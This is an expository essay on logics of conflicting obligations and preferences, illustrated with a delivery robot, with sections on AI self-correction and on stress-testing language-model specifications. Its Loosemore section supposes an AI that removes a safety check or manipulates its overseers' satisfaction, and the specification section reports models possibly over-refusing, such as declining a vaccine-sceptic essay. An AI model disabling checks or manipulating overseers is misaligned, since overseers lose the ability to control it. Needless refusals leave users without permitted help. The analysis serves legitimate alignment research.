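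If a proposition must follow from *every* set, the obligations never conflict, but few remain. The robot's only obligation that isn't a tautology is not to use both the lift and the stairs. This cautious reading is more helpful for Ada, because it implies that she ought to go to the circus or the meeting, so the conflict doesn't excuse staying at home. Both readings preserve the Smith inference, since two compatible rules form a single maximal set.

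The robot gets a definite answer if the designer also ranks the rules by priority. Horty and Jörg Hansen have worked on accounts of this sort, and Goble describes a procedure close to one of Hansen's. It starts with the highest-priority rule that the agent can follow, then goes down the list, accepting each rule compatible with all those accepted so far. If the delivery rule comes first and the lift ban second, the robot accepts both, rejects the stairs ban and takes the stairs. Eight propositions are then obligatory, the other eight are impermissible, and none is both.

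Comparing the robot's rules two at a time and dropping the weaker rule in each incompatible pair would not resolve the conflict, because every pair is compatible.

Sometimes the designer can rank only some of the rules. If the lift ban outranks the other two but those two are not ranked against each other, Goble's procedure tries both orders and keeps what they have in common. The robot then ought not to use the lift, but whether it should deliver by the stairs remains open.

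Ranking discards whole rules, so the result depends on how the text is divided into rules. If the insurer had written "don't use the stairs and don't make noise after ten" as one rule, rejecting it would also remove the limit on noise. If the insurer had written two rules, the robot would still have to be quiet after ten.

Priorities can also go out of date. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) point out that people often add exceptions or change their minds, so norms that were once compatible may conflict. Their calculus keeps inheritance but makes obligations defeasible, meaning that other information can override them, and they prove that it resolves such conflicts.

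#### Weakening inheritance or the underlying logic

If we keep aggregation and drop inheritance entirely, the robot is obligated to follow all three rules, which is impossible, but nothing else follows from that obligation. The delivery rule and the lift ban still combine into "take the stairs and not the lift", but the robot can't derive "take the stairs" from this, because dropping part of a conjunction is a case of inheritance.

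One could restore the Smith inference directly by adding the rule that when p and "if p then q" are both obligatory, so is q. The delivery rule is equivalent to "if you don't use the lift, use the stairs", so together with the lift ban it makes "take the stairs" obligatory. Goble shows that this rule, too, yields obligations it shouldn't. Suppose that p and not-p are both obligatory. The conditional "if p, then not-p and the vase breaks" is true exactly when p is false, so it is equivalent to not-p and therefore obligatory. Since p is obligatory too, the new rule yields an obligation to make p false and break the vase. With the stairs ban in place, the robot ought to stay off the stairs and break the vase. "Break the vase" is not obligatory separately, but the robot still has to break the vase to meet the combined obligation.

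Goble's own logics keep a restricted form of inheritance, in which an obligation passes to its consequences only if its negation is not also obligatory, so an impossible obligation passes nothing on. But a designer who lists obligations does not usually state which of them are unopposed. To derive "take the stairs", the designer must also state that taking the stairs and not the lift is permissible.

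Straßer (2010), in *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas*, finds further problems in Goble's versions for conditional obligations. An obligation that holds under one condition should usually still hold when we add an irrelevant condition, but some added conditions do cancel it. According to Straßer, Goble's rule for separating these cases gives counterintuitive results in some examples and leads to explosion in others.

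*Paraconsistent* logics reject the principle of explosion itself. The robot's impossible obligation then implies each of the three rules but not "break the vase". To do this, they have to block a step in the proof about the lift and the customer, typically disjunctive syllogism. If a statement can be both true and false, "the lift works or the customer is at home" may be true because the lift works, even though it also doesn't work, so we learn nothing about the customer. But "lift or stairs, and not the lift, so the stairs" is also a disjunctive syllogism, so a logic that blocks it everywhere loses the Smith inference as well.

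The table compares most of these repairs. It leaves out paraconsistent logic, where a statement no longer corresponds to a set of ordinary outcomes, and Goble's restricted rule, where the result depends on which permissions the designer adds.

| Treatment of the three rules | Obligatory propositions out of 16 | Does "take the stairs" follow from the delivery rule and lift ban alone? |
|---|---|---|
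| Full aggregation and inheritance | 16 | yes |
| No aggregation | 7 | no |
| Aggregation of compatible obligations only | 15 | yes |
| Whatever follows from some maximal set | 14 | yes |
| Whatever follows from every maximal set | 2 | yes |
| Priority: delivery rule, lift ban, stairs ban | 8 | yes |
| Aggregation without inheritance | 7 | no |

The priority ranking works best for an agent that has to act, because only it selects a single route. It requires the designer to supply information that the three rules don't contain.

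### Agents that set goals aside

*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) applies the same idea to an agent whose knowledge changes over time. The agent's ranked goals may be inconsistent with one another, so it pursues a consistent selection and marks the rest as inactive instead of deleting them.

In their example, an agent wants, in order of priority, to always be rich, to eventually get a PhD and to always be happy. It knows that the PhD is incompatible with each of the other two goals. The agent starts with all the futures it considers possible and narrows them to those in which it is always rich. None of these includes a PhD, so it makes that goal inactive and moves on to happiness, which is compatible with wealth. The PhD ranks above happiness but doesn't block it, because the agent has already set the PhD aside.

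The agent recomputes this selection whenever its knowledge changes. Suppose it learns that it cannot always be rich but could still get the PhD. The same procedure then makes the PhD active and happiness inactive. An agent that had permanently dropped the PhD could not make this switch.

The closest equivalent for the delivery robot is to store the insurer's ban on stairs, so that it can return to obeying it if the manager allows use of the lift again. However, frequent switching can waste effort, because Khan and Lespérance's agent abandons a goal it is pursuing whenever a conflicting goal of higher priority becomes achievable.

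In their model, an agent also knows whatever is true in all the situations it considers possible, so it never overlooks a conflict among its goals. A real program has to look for conflicts, and many arise only in some circumstances. For example, the robot's three rules are compatible when the customer lives on the ground floor and the delivery rule doesn't apply.

### Would an advanced system correct itself?

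*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues for a version of the view that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice and fix any contradiction in its design. The paper responds to scenarios in which an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness puts everybody on a dopamine drip, although people protest that this isn't what they meant.

Loosemore thinks such scenarios assume a particular kind of machine, which stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and treats its conclusions as beyond question. He calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Yet an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to cut a search short. According to Loosemore, it could not accept the contradiction between this knowledge and its refusal to reconsider. It would probably redesign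 itself to weigh as much context as possible, much as he believes human minds do, and give up the drip.

Loosemore concludes that even the worst-designed machine of this type would never become one of the monsters in the scenarios. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, another version of the essay, makes the weaker claim that the machine would make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer".

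He describes a contradiction between a belief ("my reasoning can go wrong") and a way of operating (carrying out the plan that scores highest), not between two duties. These are logically consistent, just as "the designers would hate this plan" is consistent with "choose the plan with the highest score", so a program can contain both indefinitely. A contradiction arises only if the machine has a further requirement, such as "never carry out a plan that the designers would hate", and whether it has that requirement is what is in dispute.

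Even if the requirements really do contradict each other, it follows only that the machine can't keep them all, not which one it should drop. The robot can restore consistency by giving up the delivery rule, the lift ban or the stairs ban, but these are not equally good corrections. A machine that finds a conflict between its goal and a safety check could likewise remove the check. It has to choose by some standard, and that standard may be the faulty one that caused the conflict.

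The same issue comes up in Loosemore's discussion of "checking code", which would make an AI ask its programmers whether a plan matches their intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore objects that the machine was supposed to ask before acting, and that efficiency is no excuse for skipping this step. This is a fair objection if asking is a constraint that outranks the goal, but Yudkowsky's worry still applies if the programmers' approval is just another quantity to maximise. The designer has to decide which it is, however intelligent the machine may be.

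However, a designer can specify in advance what the machine should do when it finds a contradiction, such as stop and ask for help. This gives Loosemore much of the safety he wants, but that safety comes from an extra rule with a very high priority.

### Language models under contradictory principles

Developers now train language models using a *model specification*, a long document of principles and examples for the model's behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested these documents for conflicts by looking for questions on which models disagree.

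They started from a list of 3,307 values, drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one example, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Together with versions that favour one of the two values, these requests made up more than 410,000 scenarios.

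Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. Each answer was rated from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. In a set of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues next checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models, including one of the five, judged the answers by majority vote. In the table, an answer fails if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

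| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| the whole pool | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| high disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most here because if five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer would comply. In a further breakdown by level of disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. This is good evidence that disagreement helps locate problems, but it does not prove that every case where all five failed is a contradiction, since a sixth answer might have passed. The researchers also designed the requests to be difficult, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into a conflict.

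Some of the conflicts look real. Under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also limit help that could cause harm. For a request with both legitimate and dangerous uses, refusing violates the first principle and helping violates the second.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether language models derive everything from such conflicts, but their examples look nothing like explosion. If a model strictly applied aggregation and inheritance to contradictory principles, every possible answer would be both obligatory and forbidden, and its actual answer might have nothing to do with the request. Instead, the models help, refuse, or refuse and offer something else. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, and some suggested safer ways to protect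 oneself. In the earlier tests on obligation and permission, models often didn't apply even the inference behind axiom D consistently, so it would be surprising if they strictly derived everything.

There is better evidence that different models resolve the same conflict differently. The five OpenAI models had the same specification, yet the researchers collected 26,295 varied scenarios in which the models strongly disagreed. They collected 21,953 such scenarios for o3 and its smaller relative, o4-mini.

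These differences are not random, however. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok efficiency, although the pattern was more mixed for values such as social equity. Each model seems to have something like its own unwritten priority ranking. The comparison is between models, so it does not show whether a single model would resolve the same conflict the same way twice.

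Language models are neural networks, so they are closer to the context-weighing systems Loosemore favours than to the logical machines he criticises. As he would expect, they avoid the logical collapse. But weighing the context did not lead them to the same side of a conflict, even when they came from the same company.

A designer also can't count on models to agree about where the conflicts are. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%, and any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of them. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini judged the refusal compliant because the specification lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's interests, while Claude judged it a violation because the specification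 allows users to have their own material transformed.

Agreement between models can hide a problem too. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this violates the principle that no topic is off limits. They compare the request to an example in the specification where the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without moralising. The comparison is debatable, because a business plan doesn't have to contain false claims about health. But if they are right, a search for disagreement would have missed this conflict, since all five models resolved it the same way.

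## Deriving good and bad from a ranking of outcomes

The closure rules above start from propositions already labelled good, bad or obligatory. A designer can instead rank outcomes and derive from the ranking which propositions are good. This requires a rule for getting from outcomes to propositions, and some natural rules reintroduce ties and contradictions, even though a consistent ranking contains no conflicting labels for inference to spread.

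A ranking also has no built-in boundary between good and bad, so "good" needs its own definition. Losing one parcel is better than losing two, but that doesn't make it good. *Detaching Betterness From Value* uses examples to suggest that "x is better than y" implies neither that x has any value nor that y has any disvalue.

### Two definitions of "good"

In 1919, the philosopher Albert Brogan defined "good" as "better than its negation". Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa proposed an alternative in 1966. They call a proposition *indifferent* if it is neither better nor worse than its negation, which is presumably true of "the parcel's serial number is even". A proposition is then good if it is better than some indifferent proposition, and bad if some indifferent proposition is better than it.

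Asymmetry is enough to stop anything from being both good and bad on Brogan's definition. Chisholm and Sosa's definition prevents this only if all indifferent propositions are also equally good, because a proposition that was better than one indifferent proposition and worse than another would be both good and bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) reproduces a proof that all indifferent propositions are equally good, from a system that Sören Halldén published in 1957. The proof uses *contraposition*, the principle that if q is better than r, then not-r is better than not-q.

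1. Suppose that q and r are both indifferent, but q is better than r.
2. By contraposition, not-r is better than not-q.
3. Since r ties with not-r and q ties with not-q, r is better than q.
4. This contradicts step 1, so q cannot be better than r.

Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’*, discusses the separate complaint that earlier definitions of this kind rule out some reasonable theories of value by definition alone. For example, under Chisholm and Sosa's definition, if a theory has no indifferent propositions, then nothing is good or bad, even if some things are much better than others.

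Both definitions compare propositions, but the robot's ranking compares outcomes. The designer therefore has to decide when one set of outcomes is better than another, a step that logicians call *preference lifting*.

### Comparing every outcome with every other

The simplest rule is that p is at least as good as q if every outcome in p is at least as good as every outcome in q. This all-or-nothing reading made six of the robot's eight outcomes tie. The "no tradeoffs" theorem of Doyle and colleagues shows that the robot's case is typical.

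The theorem assumes several goods, each at least as good as its negation in the all-or-nothing sense. Any two of them must be independent, meaning that each can hold without the other. An outcome is a partial success if it satisfies at least one good and fails at least one. According to the theorem, all partial successes tie. The proof starts with any two partial successes, x and y.

1. If x satisfies a good that y fails, x is at least as good as y by assumption.
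2. Otherwise, y satisfies every good that x satisfies. Choose a good p that x satisfies and a good q that y fails. Since y satisfies p, these are two different goods.
3. By independence, some outcome z satisfies q and fails p.
4. Because of p, x is at least as good as z. Because of q, z is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as y.
5. The same argument with x and y swapped shows that y is at least as good as x, so they tie.

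If there are n goods and every combination of them is possible, 2ⁿ − 2 of the 2ⁿ outcomes tie. With twenty goods, 1,048,574 of the 1,048,576 outcomes tie. Adding objectives to make the specification more precise therefore reduces the share of outcomes that the ranking distinguishes.

The tie also spoils the classification of propositions. Suppose complete success ranks above the six tied outcomes and complete failure below them. "The vase stays intact" is then good, as the designer wanted, but so is "everything succeeds, or the vase breaks and something else succeeds". Every proposition that includes complete success and excludes complete failure is good, and 64 of the 256 propositions meet this condition.

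A strict reading turns the tie into a contradiction. Suppose p is good only if every outcome in p is strictly better than every outcome outside it, and that delivery and an intact vase are both good. Then D–– must be better than –V–, because the parcel arrives in D–– but not in –V–. But –V– must also be better than D––, because the vase is intact in –V– but not in D––, so no ranking satisfies both requirements.

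The argument applies to any two goods that can each occur without the other, so under the strict reading, whenever two outcomes are both good, one must imply the other. "The parcel arrives by noon" and "the parcel arrives by one" meet this condition because the first implies the second. The all-or-nothing rule is therefore adequate for a single scale such as lateness, but not for the usual case of several objectives.

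Another rule compares only the best outcomes on each side. A proposition is then good exactly when it contains all the top-ranked outcomes, which is how standard deontic logic defines obligation. This removes the contradictions, but "the parcel arrives or the vase breaks" becomes good again, as in Ross's paradox. In 2021, Shi and Sun studied a stricter rule that compares the best outcomes with each other and the worst with each other. Under this rule the disjunction is no longer good, because it includes complete failure. But the rule ignores everything between the extremes, so if the robot's ranking has a single best and a single worst outcome, the same 64 propositions are good as before.

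### Holding everything else equal

The ceteris paribus reading avoids the contradiction between D–– and –V– by never comparing them directly, since they differ in two features. Its weakness is that changing the framing can change the goals.

Wellman and Doyle illustrate this with three statements: "I am wearing a raincoat", "I am out in the rain" and "my dog has no fleas". The speaker prefers to wear the coat when out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. If these statements are the three features, then staying out of the rain is a goal, and so is having a dog without fleas. Neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, because the speaker's preference between them depends on being out in the rain.

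We can replace the feature about rain with two others, "I am wearing the coat and not out in the rain" and "I am not wearing the coat and not out in the rain". The full set of features still identifies every outcome. But when the speaker is out of the rain, taking off the coat changes both new features, so no comparison holds everything else equal. In the rain, both are false with or without the coat, so the only comparisons left are those made there. The coat is always better in the rain, so wearing it becomes a goal. A mirror-image choice of features makes *not* wearing it a goal.

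| Features held fixed, besides the fleas | Comparisons left | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| "in the rain" | in the rain and out of it | neither |
| "coat and no rain", "no coat and no rain" | in the rain only | wearing the coat |
| "coat and rain", "no coat and rain" | out of the rain only | not wearing the coat |

Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 2 generalises the example. A *strict* goal is a goal whose negation is not also a goal. Suppose that in some framing neither p nor not-p is a strict goal. Then either p makes no difference to preference in any framing, or p is a strict goal in one framing and not-p is a strict goal in another. None of the features in these two framings is redundant, so banning redundant features would not rule out either framing.

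A designer might hope to avoid the problem by using only *exact* framings, in which every combination of features is possible. Wellman and Doyle state that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. This does not hold in general, and the robot provides a counterexample. Its three features form an exact framing, and with utilities of 10 for delivery, 6 for the vase and 3 for the battery, an intact vase is a strict goal. Suppose we describe the same eight outcomes by four other features:

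- the vase is intact
- the battery is charged
- the parcel arrives and the vase is intact
- the parcel does not arrive and the vase is broken

We can change the first feature and keep the other three fixed only if the last two are both false. In that case, either the parcel arrives and the vase breaks, or neither happens. We therefore compare D–C (worth 13) with –VC (worth 9), and D–– (worth 10) with –V– (worth 6). The outcome with the broken vase is better each time, so "the vase breaks" is a strict goal in this framing.

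No sensible person would describe a delivery this way, but the ranking doesn't rule it out. What counts as a goal therefore depends partly on the designer's judgement about which features are natural, even though the definition appears to settle it. *A preference logic for rational actions* (Huang, Masuch and Polos, 1996) notes a related mismatch in logics of action, where goals usually depend on context but people usually state them without it.

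Wellman and Doyle suggest several ways to restructure a goal like wearing the raincoat. The designer can build the condition into the goal ("I am wearing the coat or I am not out in the rain"), replace it with a more fundamental one ("I am dry"), or state the goal only for outcomes in which it rains. All of these require the designer to know why or when the coat matters.

*Conditional preference networks*, or CP-nets, are a systematic version of conditional goals. The designer draws an arrow from each feature to any feature whose preferred value depends on it, and writes a small table of preferences for each case. For the raincoat, an arrow runs from rain to coat, and the tables contain three entries: no rain is better than rain, the coat is better in the rain, and no coat is better otherwise. If we ignore the dog, these entries rank all four outcomes.

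1. No coat and no rain is better than a coat and no rain.
2. A coat and no rain is better than a coat and rain.
3. A coat and rain is better than no coat and rain.

The network fixes the framing, so nobody can later reverse a preference by redescribing the outcomes. But the designer has to notice and include every dependence between features.

Even with a fixed framing, combining ceteris paribus comparisons can lead to invalid conclusions. Doyle and colleagues extend these comparisons to any two propositions, p and q, by comparing outcomes in which p is true and q false with outcomes in which q is true and p false, while keeping the features irrelevant to p and q the same. If q is a tautology, no outcome makes p true and q false, so there are no pairs to compare, and p and q count as equally desirable. Every proposition ties with the tautology in this way, so if we apply transitivity, all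 propositions tie with each other. Doyle and colleagues point out that their relation is not transitive in general, and they prove transitivity only for restricted cases, such as comparisons between three different features.

Tautologies and contradictions are also desires under their definition, though not strict ones, and they leave open whether any reasonable account could avoid this. Huang, Masuch and Polos (1996) present a logic with a preference operator in *ALX, an Action Logic for Agents with Bounded Rationality*. In this logic, theorems need not be goals, and goals need not be closed under logical implication.

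### Axioms for "and" and "or"

The early preference logicians wrote axioms for preferences between propositions directly, rather than deriving those preferences from a ranking of outcomes. Their axioms worked poorly for compound propositions.

The principle of *amplification* in von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) states that if p is better than q, then "p and r" is better than "q and r", and likewise with not-r in place of r. The principle expresses "all else equal" as an axiom, but it fails if r can be any proposition.

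1. Suppose that "the parcel arrives" is better than "the vase stays intact".
2. Let r be "the parcel arrives and the vase stays intact".
3. "The parcel arrives, and r" is equivalent to r, and so is "the vase stays intact, and r".
4. By amplification, r is better than r, which is impossible.

The argument works for any pair of propositions, so an unrestricted axiom would rule out all strict preferences. Von Wright applied the axiom only when r is a basic statement that does not occur in p or q. As a result, his logic lacks the usual freedom to substitute one statement for another throughout a law.

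The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences lists two *distribution* axioms for disjunction among proposals that are partly controversial. Under the first, "p or q" is at least as good as r if and only if p and q are each at least as good as r. Under the second, r is at least as good as "p or q" if and only if r is at least as good as each of p and q. Together, the axioms imply that any two propositions are equally good.

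1. "p or q" is at least as good as itself.
2. Distributing over the "or" on the left, p is at least as good as "p or q".
3. Distributing over the "or" on the right, p is at least as good as q.
4. Starting with q in step 2 shows that q is at least as good as p, so they tie.

The all-or-nothing comparison satisfies both axioms and avoids this particular collapse only because step 1 fails. Under this comparison, "the parcel arrives" is not at least as good as itself, because D–– is not at least as good as DVC.

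Hansson (1968), in *Fundamental axioms for preference relations*, examined several such distribution axioms developed by Halldén, von Wright, Chisholm and Sosa, and others. He proved some of their consequences and argued that these were too peculiar to fit the intended meaning of "preference". He concluded that preference distributes over "or" only in very restricted contexts, if ever.

The same problem arises when a robot chooses between the lift and the stairs. Suppose that taking the lift means it either arrives early or gets stuck, and that the lift is better than the stairs because it rarely breaks down. By distribution, getting stuck in the lift would also have to be better than taking the stairs. A sensible ranking of "early or stuck" depends on how likely each outcome is, but the axioms don't account for likelihood.

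### Averaging over the outcomes

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey used probabilities to value propositions. The *desirability* of a proposition is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true:

desirability of p = (sum of probability × utility over the outcomes in p) ÷ (probability of p)

In Ross's letter example, suppose mailing the letter has a utility of 10, burning it −100 and doing neither 0, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 respectively. The desirability of "mailed or burned" is then (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × −100) ÷ 0.2 = −45. The table shows every proposition except the contradiction, which has no outcomes to average.

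| Proposition | Desirability | Desirability of its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| mailed | 10 | −11.1 | good |
| burned | −100 | 1.1 | bad |
| neither | 0 | −45 | good |
| mailed or burned | −45 | 0 | bad |
| mailed or neither | 1.1 | −100 | good |
| burned or neither | −11.1 | 10 | bad |
| tautology | −9 | undefined | neither good nor bad |

The verdicts in the table follow Brogan's definition. Nothing can be both good and bad under this definition, because one number can't be both higher and lower than another.

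Comparing a proposition with the tautology is a second way to check each verdict. The tautology's desirability is the agent's overall expectation, which equals the probability of p times the desirability of p, plus the probability of not-p times the desirability of not-p. If p and not-p differ in desirability and both have nonzero probability, the expectation lies strictly between them. A proposition is therefore good if it is more desirable than the expectation. Here the expectation is −9, so "neither" is good even though its utility is 0. If p and not-p are equally desirable, their desirability equals the expectation, so all indifferent propositions tie, as Chisholm and Sosa's definition requires.

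Averaging achieves this even though it violates contraposition. "Mailed" is better than "neither" (10 against 0), so by contraposition "not neither" should be better than "not mailed", but it is much worse (−45 against −11.1). Nicholas Rescher's models of preference, from the 1960s, keep contraposition by requiring a proposition and its negation to have opposite values. Then if "burned" is worth −100, "not burned" has to be worth 100, although not burning a letter usually means nothing happens to it.

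Neither closure rule holds. Goodness does not spread upwards, because "mailed" is good and implies "mailed or burned", which is bad. To see that it does not spread downwards either, suppose the robot's eight outcomes are equally likely and have the utilities above. "The vase is intact" is good because its average utility is 12.5, compared with 9.5 overall. –V– implies that the vase is intact, but it is bad because its utility is 6.

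The table counts the propositions each method classifies under these same utilities. It covers 254 of the 256 propositions, leaving out the tautology and the contradiction. The ceteris paribus row uses the robot's three original features and the definition of Doyle and colleagues. Every row has as many bad propositions as good ones.

| How p is compared with not-p | Good | Neither | "The vase is intact" | "Delivered or broken" |
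|---|---|---|---|---|
| every outcome with every other | 7 | 240 | neither | neither |
| everything else equal | 13 | 228 | good | neither |
| best outcome with best | 127 | 0 | good | good |
| average, all outcomes equally likely | 119 | 16 | good | good |

The first two methods leave most propositions unclassified, so a planner using them would often have to use the ranking of outcomes directly. Averaging classifies nearly every proposition as good or bad. It even makes "delivered or broken" good here, because four of the six outcomes in that set include a delivery.

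### What the averages depend on

That last result would change if the robot were clumsier. The main drawback of averaging is that two agents with the same utilities but different beliefs can disagree about what is good. "Mailed or burned" is bad for the agent above, but for an agent that assigns probability 0.199 to mailing and 0.001 to burning, its desirability is 9.45, so it is good. With these utilities, the disjunction is good whenever mailing is more than ten times as likely as burning.

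Unlike the ceteris paribus comparison, averaging also depends on the sizes of the utilities. Suppose burning the letter has a utility of −5 instead of −100. The outcomes keep the same order, but with the original probabilities, "mailed or burned" now has an average utility of 2.5 and counts as good.

Some dependence on belief is desirable. In an example by Lang and van der Torre, a person wants to eat the sushi on a plate until he learns that the cook used old fish. His belief about what eating the sushi involves has changed, but his basic tastes have not.

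Lang and van der Torre propose that a desire should persist after the agent learns that what it desired is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as debatable, since on Jeffrey's theory a person who has become wealthy may no longer desire to become wealthy. This is because a proposition the agent is certain of has the same desirability as the tautology. If the robot is certain that the vase is intact, "the vase is intact" is therefore no longer good, and a program that protects whatever is on its list of good propositions would stop protecting the vase. The designer can avoid this by storing the utilities and recalculating the averages whenever the robot's beliefs change.

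Averages also reflect what a proposition is evidence for, even if it doesn't cause those things. Suppose the robot thinks it is equally likely to deliver the parcel, knocking over the vase on the way, or to stay where it is. The battery is charged in both cases. "The vase breaks" is then worth 13 and "the vase is intact" 9. A broken vase is good news because it is a sign that the parcel has arrived, but the robot would still gain nothing by smashing the vase.

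The ceteris paribus reading correctly treats the intact vase as desirable in itself, but it has the opposite weakness. Wellman and Doyle warn that achieving such a goal may not raise expected utility, because the goal may be related to other things that matter. Here, the agent can keep the vase intact only by giving up the delivery.

The robot could avoid acting on misleading evidence by evaluating a more specific proposition, such as "I smash the vase and stay here". But it gives this proposition a probability of zero, so the average is zero divided by zero, and the proposition's value is undefined.

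### Valuing propositions without complete outcomes

The calculations above start with utilities for complete outcomes and derive the averages. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues for starting with the propositions. He uses axioms from Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions. The value of a proposition must equal the weighted average of the values of its parts, but there need not be any complete outcomes, because an agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones.

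Demski's first reason is that valuing events directly resembles what agents can actually do. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function over complete states of the universe, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about particular propositions. An agent with a utility function over physical states would also have to work out from particles whether a vase is broken. If it values events directly, "the vase is broken" can be as basic as any statement about particles.

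His second reason is that an agent can estimate the value of its situation even when calculating the utility of a complete history might never finish. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pushing a button on any day it likes, and −10 if it never does. A program that calculates the utility of a complete history has to look through the days for a push, and if there isn't one, it searches forever. But if the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push the button, 1/4 that it will do so on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on, its expectation is 0. After one day without a push, the expectation falls to −3.3, then to −6 after two days and −7.8 after three. Pushing the button now gives it 10, so the agent has a clear reason to do it.

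The averaging requirement also lets designers detect some mistakes. If "mailed" is worth 10 and "burned" is worth −100, the value of "mailed or burned" must lie between −100 and 10. A designer who assigns it 20 has made an error, whatever the agent believes about the letter.

In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that utility functions over physical states are a problem but finds the case for this solution weak. She argues that a complete theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their values after an observation. She also doubts that expectations are so much easier to calculate. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pushed on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. We can compute whether a given program has halted by a given day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that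 the button ever gets pushed, because that is the probability that a random program halts.

Demski hopes to handle such cases with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that an agent cannot yet prove or refute. He concedes that it does not guarantee good behaviour. If waiting has some benefit, an agent with perfectly coherent values may put off pushing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually push it.

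## Preference cycles and what transitivity does to them

The methods in the previous section start from a consistent ranking of outcomes, but comparisons collected from people, votes or language models may not form one. In a *preference cycle*, a chain of comparisons returns to its start, as when A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. No two of these comparisons contradict each other, but a program that closes them under transitivity will also derive that A is better than C, which contradicts the third.

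1. A is better than B and B is better than C, so A is better than C.
2. C is better than A, so from step 1, A is better than itself.
3. B is better than C and C is better than A, so B is better than A, although A is also better than B.

The same steps work from any starting point, so each option is both better and worse than itself. This is a contradiction because strict preference is asymmetric. A program that stores only "at least as good as" derives a three-way tie instead of a contradiction, and loses all three strict preferences without warning.

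Any option that is worse than one member of a cycle and better than another also becomes part of the cycle. Options that are better than every member, or worse than every member, keep their places in the ranking.

### Which comparisons can be completed

The economist Kotaro Suzumura identified exactly which sets of comparisons avoid this collapse. A preference relation is *Suzumura consistent* if no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. A cycle made only of ties is harmless because transitivity adds only more ties.

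This condition is stricter than a ban on cycles in which every preference is strict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thousand cups of coffee contain 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999 grains of sugar. A drinker who can't taste a single grain treats neighbouring cups as ties but prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest one. That is the only strict preference, but a chain of 999 ties connects these two cups, so transitivity implies that all the cups tie.

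In 1976, Suzumura proved that a relation extends to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if it is consistent in this sense. An extension may add comparisons, but it must keep every existing tie and strict preference.

1. Suppose the relation has a cycle in which x is strictly better than y and a chain leads from y back to x. Any transitive extension makes y at least as good as x, which erases the strict preference. So an inconsistent relation has no extension.
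2. Now suppose the relation is consistent, and close it under transitivity. This could erase a strict preference for x over y only if a chain led from y back to x, and consistency rules that out.
3. Put options that now tie into groups. Choose a group that no other group beats, rank it first, and repeat with the groups that remain.

Incomplete preferences need not be cyclic. The delivery robot's three ceteris paribus goals leave some pairs of outcomes unranked but contain no cycle, and 48 complete rankings without ties agree with all three goals. No complete ranking agrees with a strict cycle. A designer can fill a gap by adding a judgement, but must drop one to remove a cycle.

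### Majorities that go in a circle

Consistent rankings can produce a cycle when someone combines them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes a company board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. These votes are possible even if each member has a transitive ranking:

- Alice ranks Z first, then X, then Y.
- Bob ranks X first, then Y, then Z.
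- Carol ranks Y first, then Z, then X.

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed such cycles in 1785. If three voters each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6%) produce a cycle.

A single agent can create the same pattern by counting how many criteria favour each option. Suppose the robot ranks its routes, from best to worst, as lift, ramp, stairs for speed; ramp, stairs, lift for quietness; and stairs, lift, ramp for battery use. If it compares routes in pairs and prefers the one that ranks higher on two of the three criteria, it prefers the lift to the ramp, the ramp to the stairs, and the stairs to the lift.

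### How far a majority cycle can reach

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that majority cycles can include every available option. His theorem applies under these conditions:

- The options are all the points of a space with at least two dimensions.
- Each of at least three voters has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closer to it.
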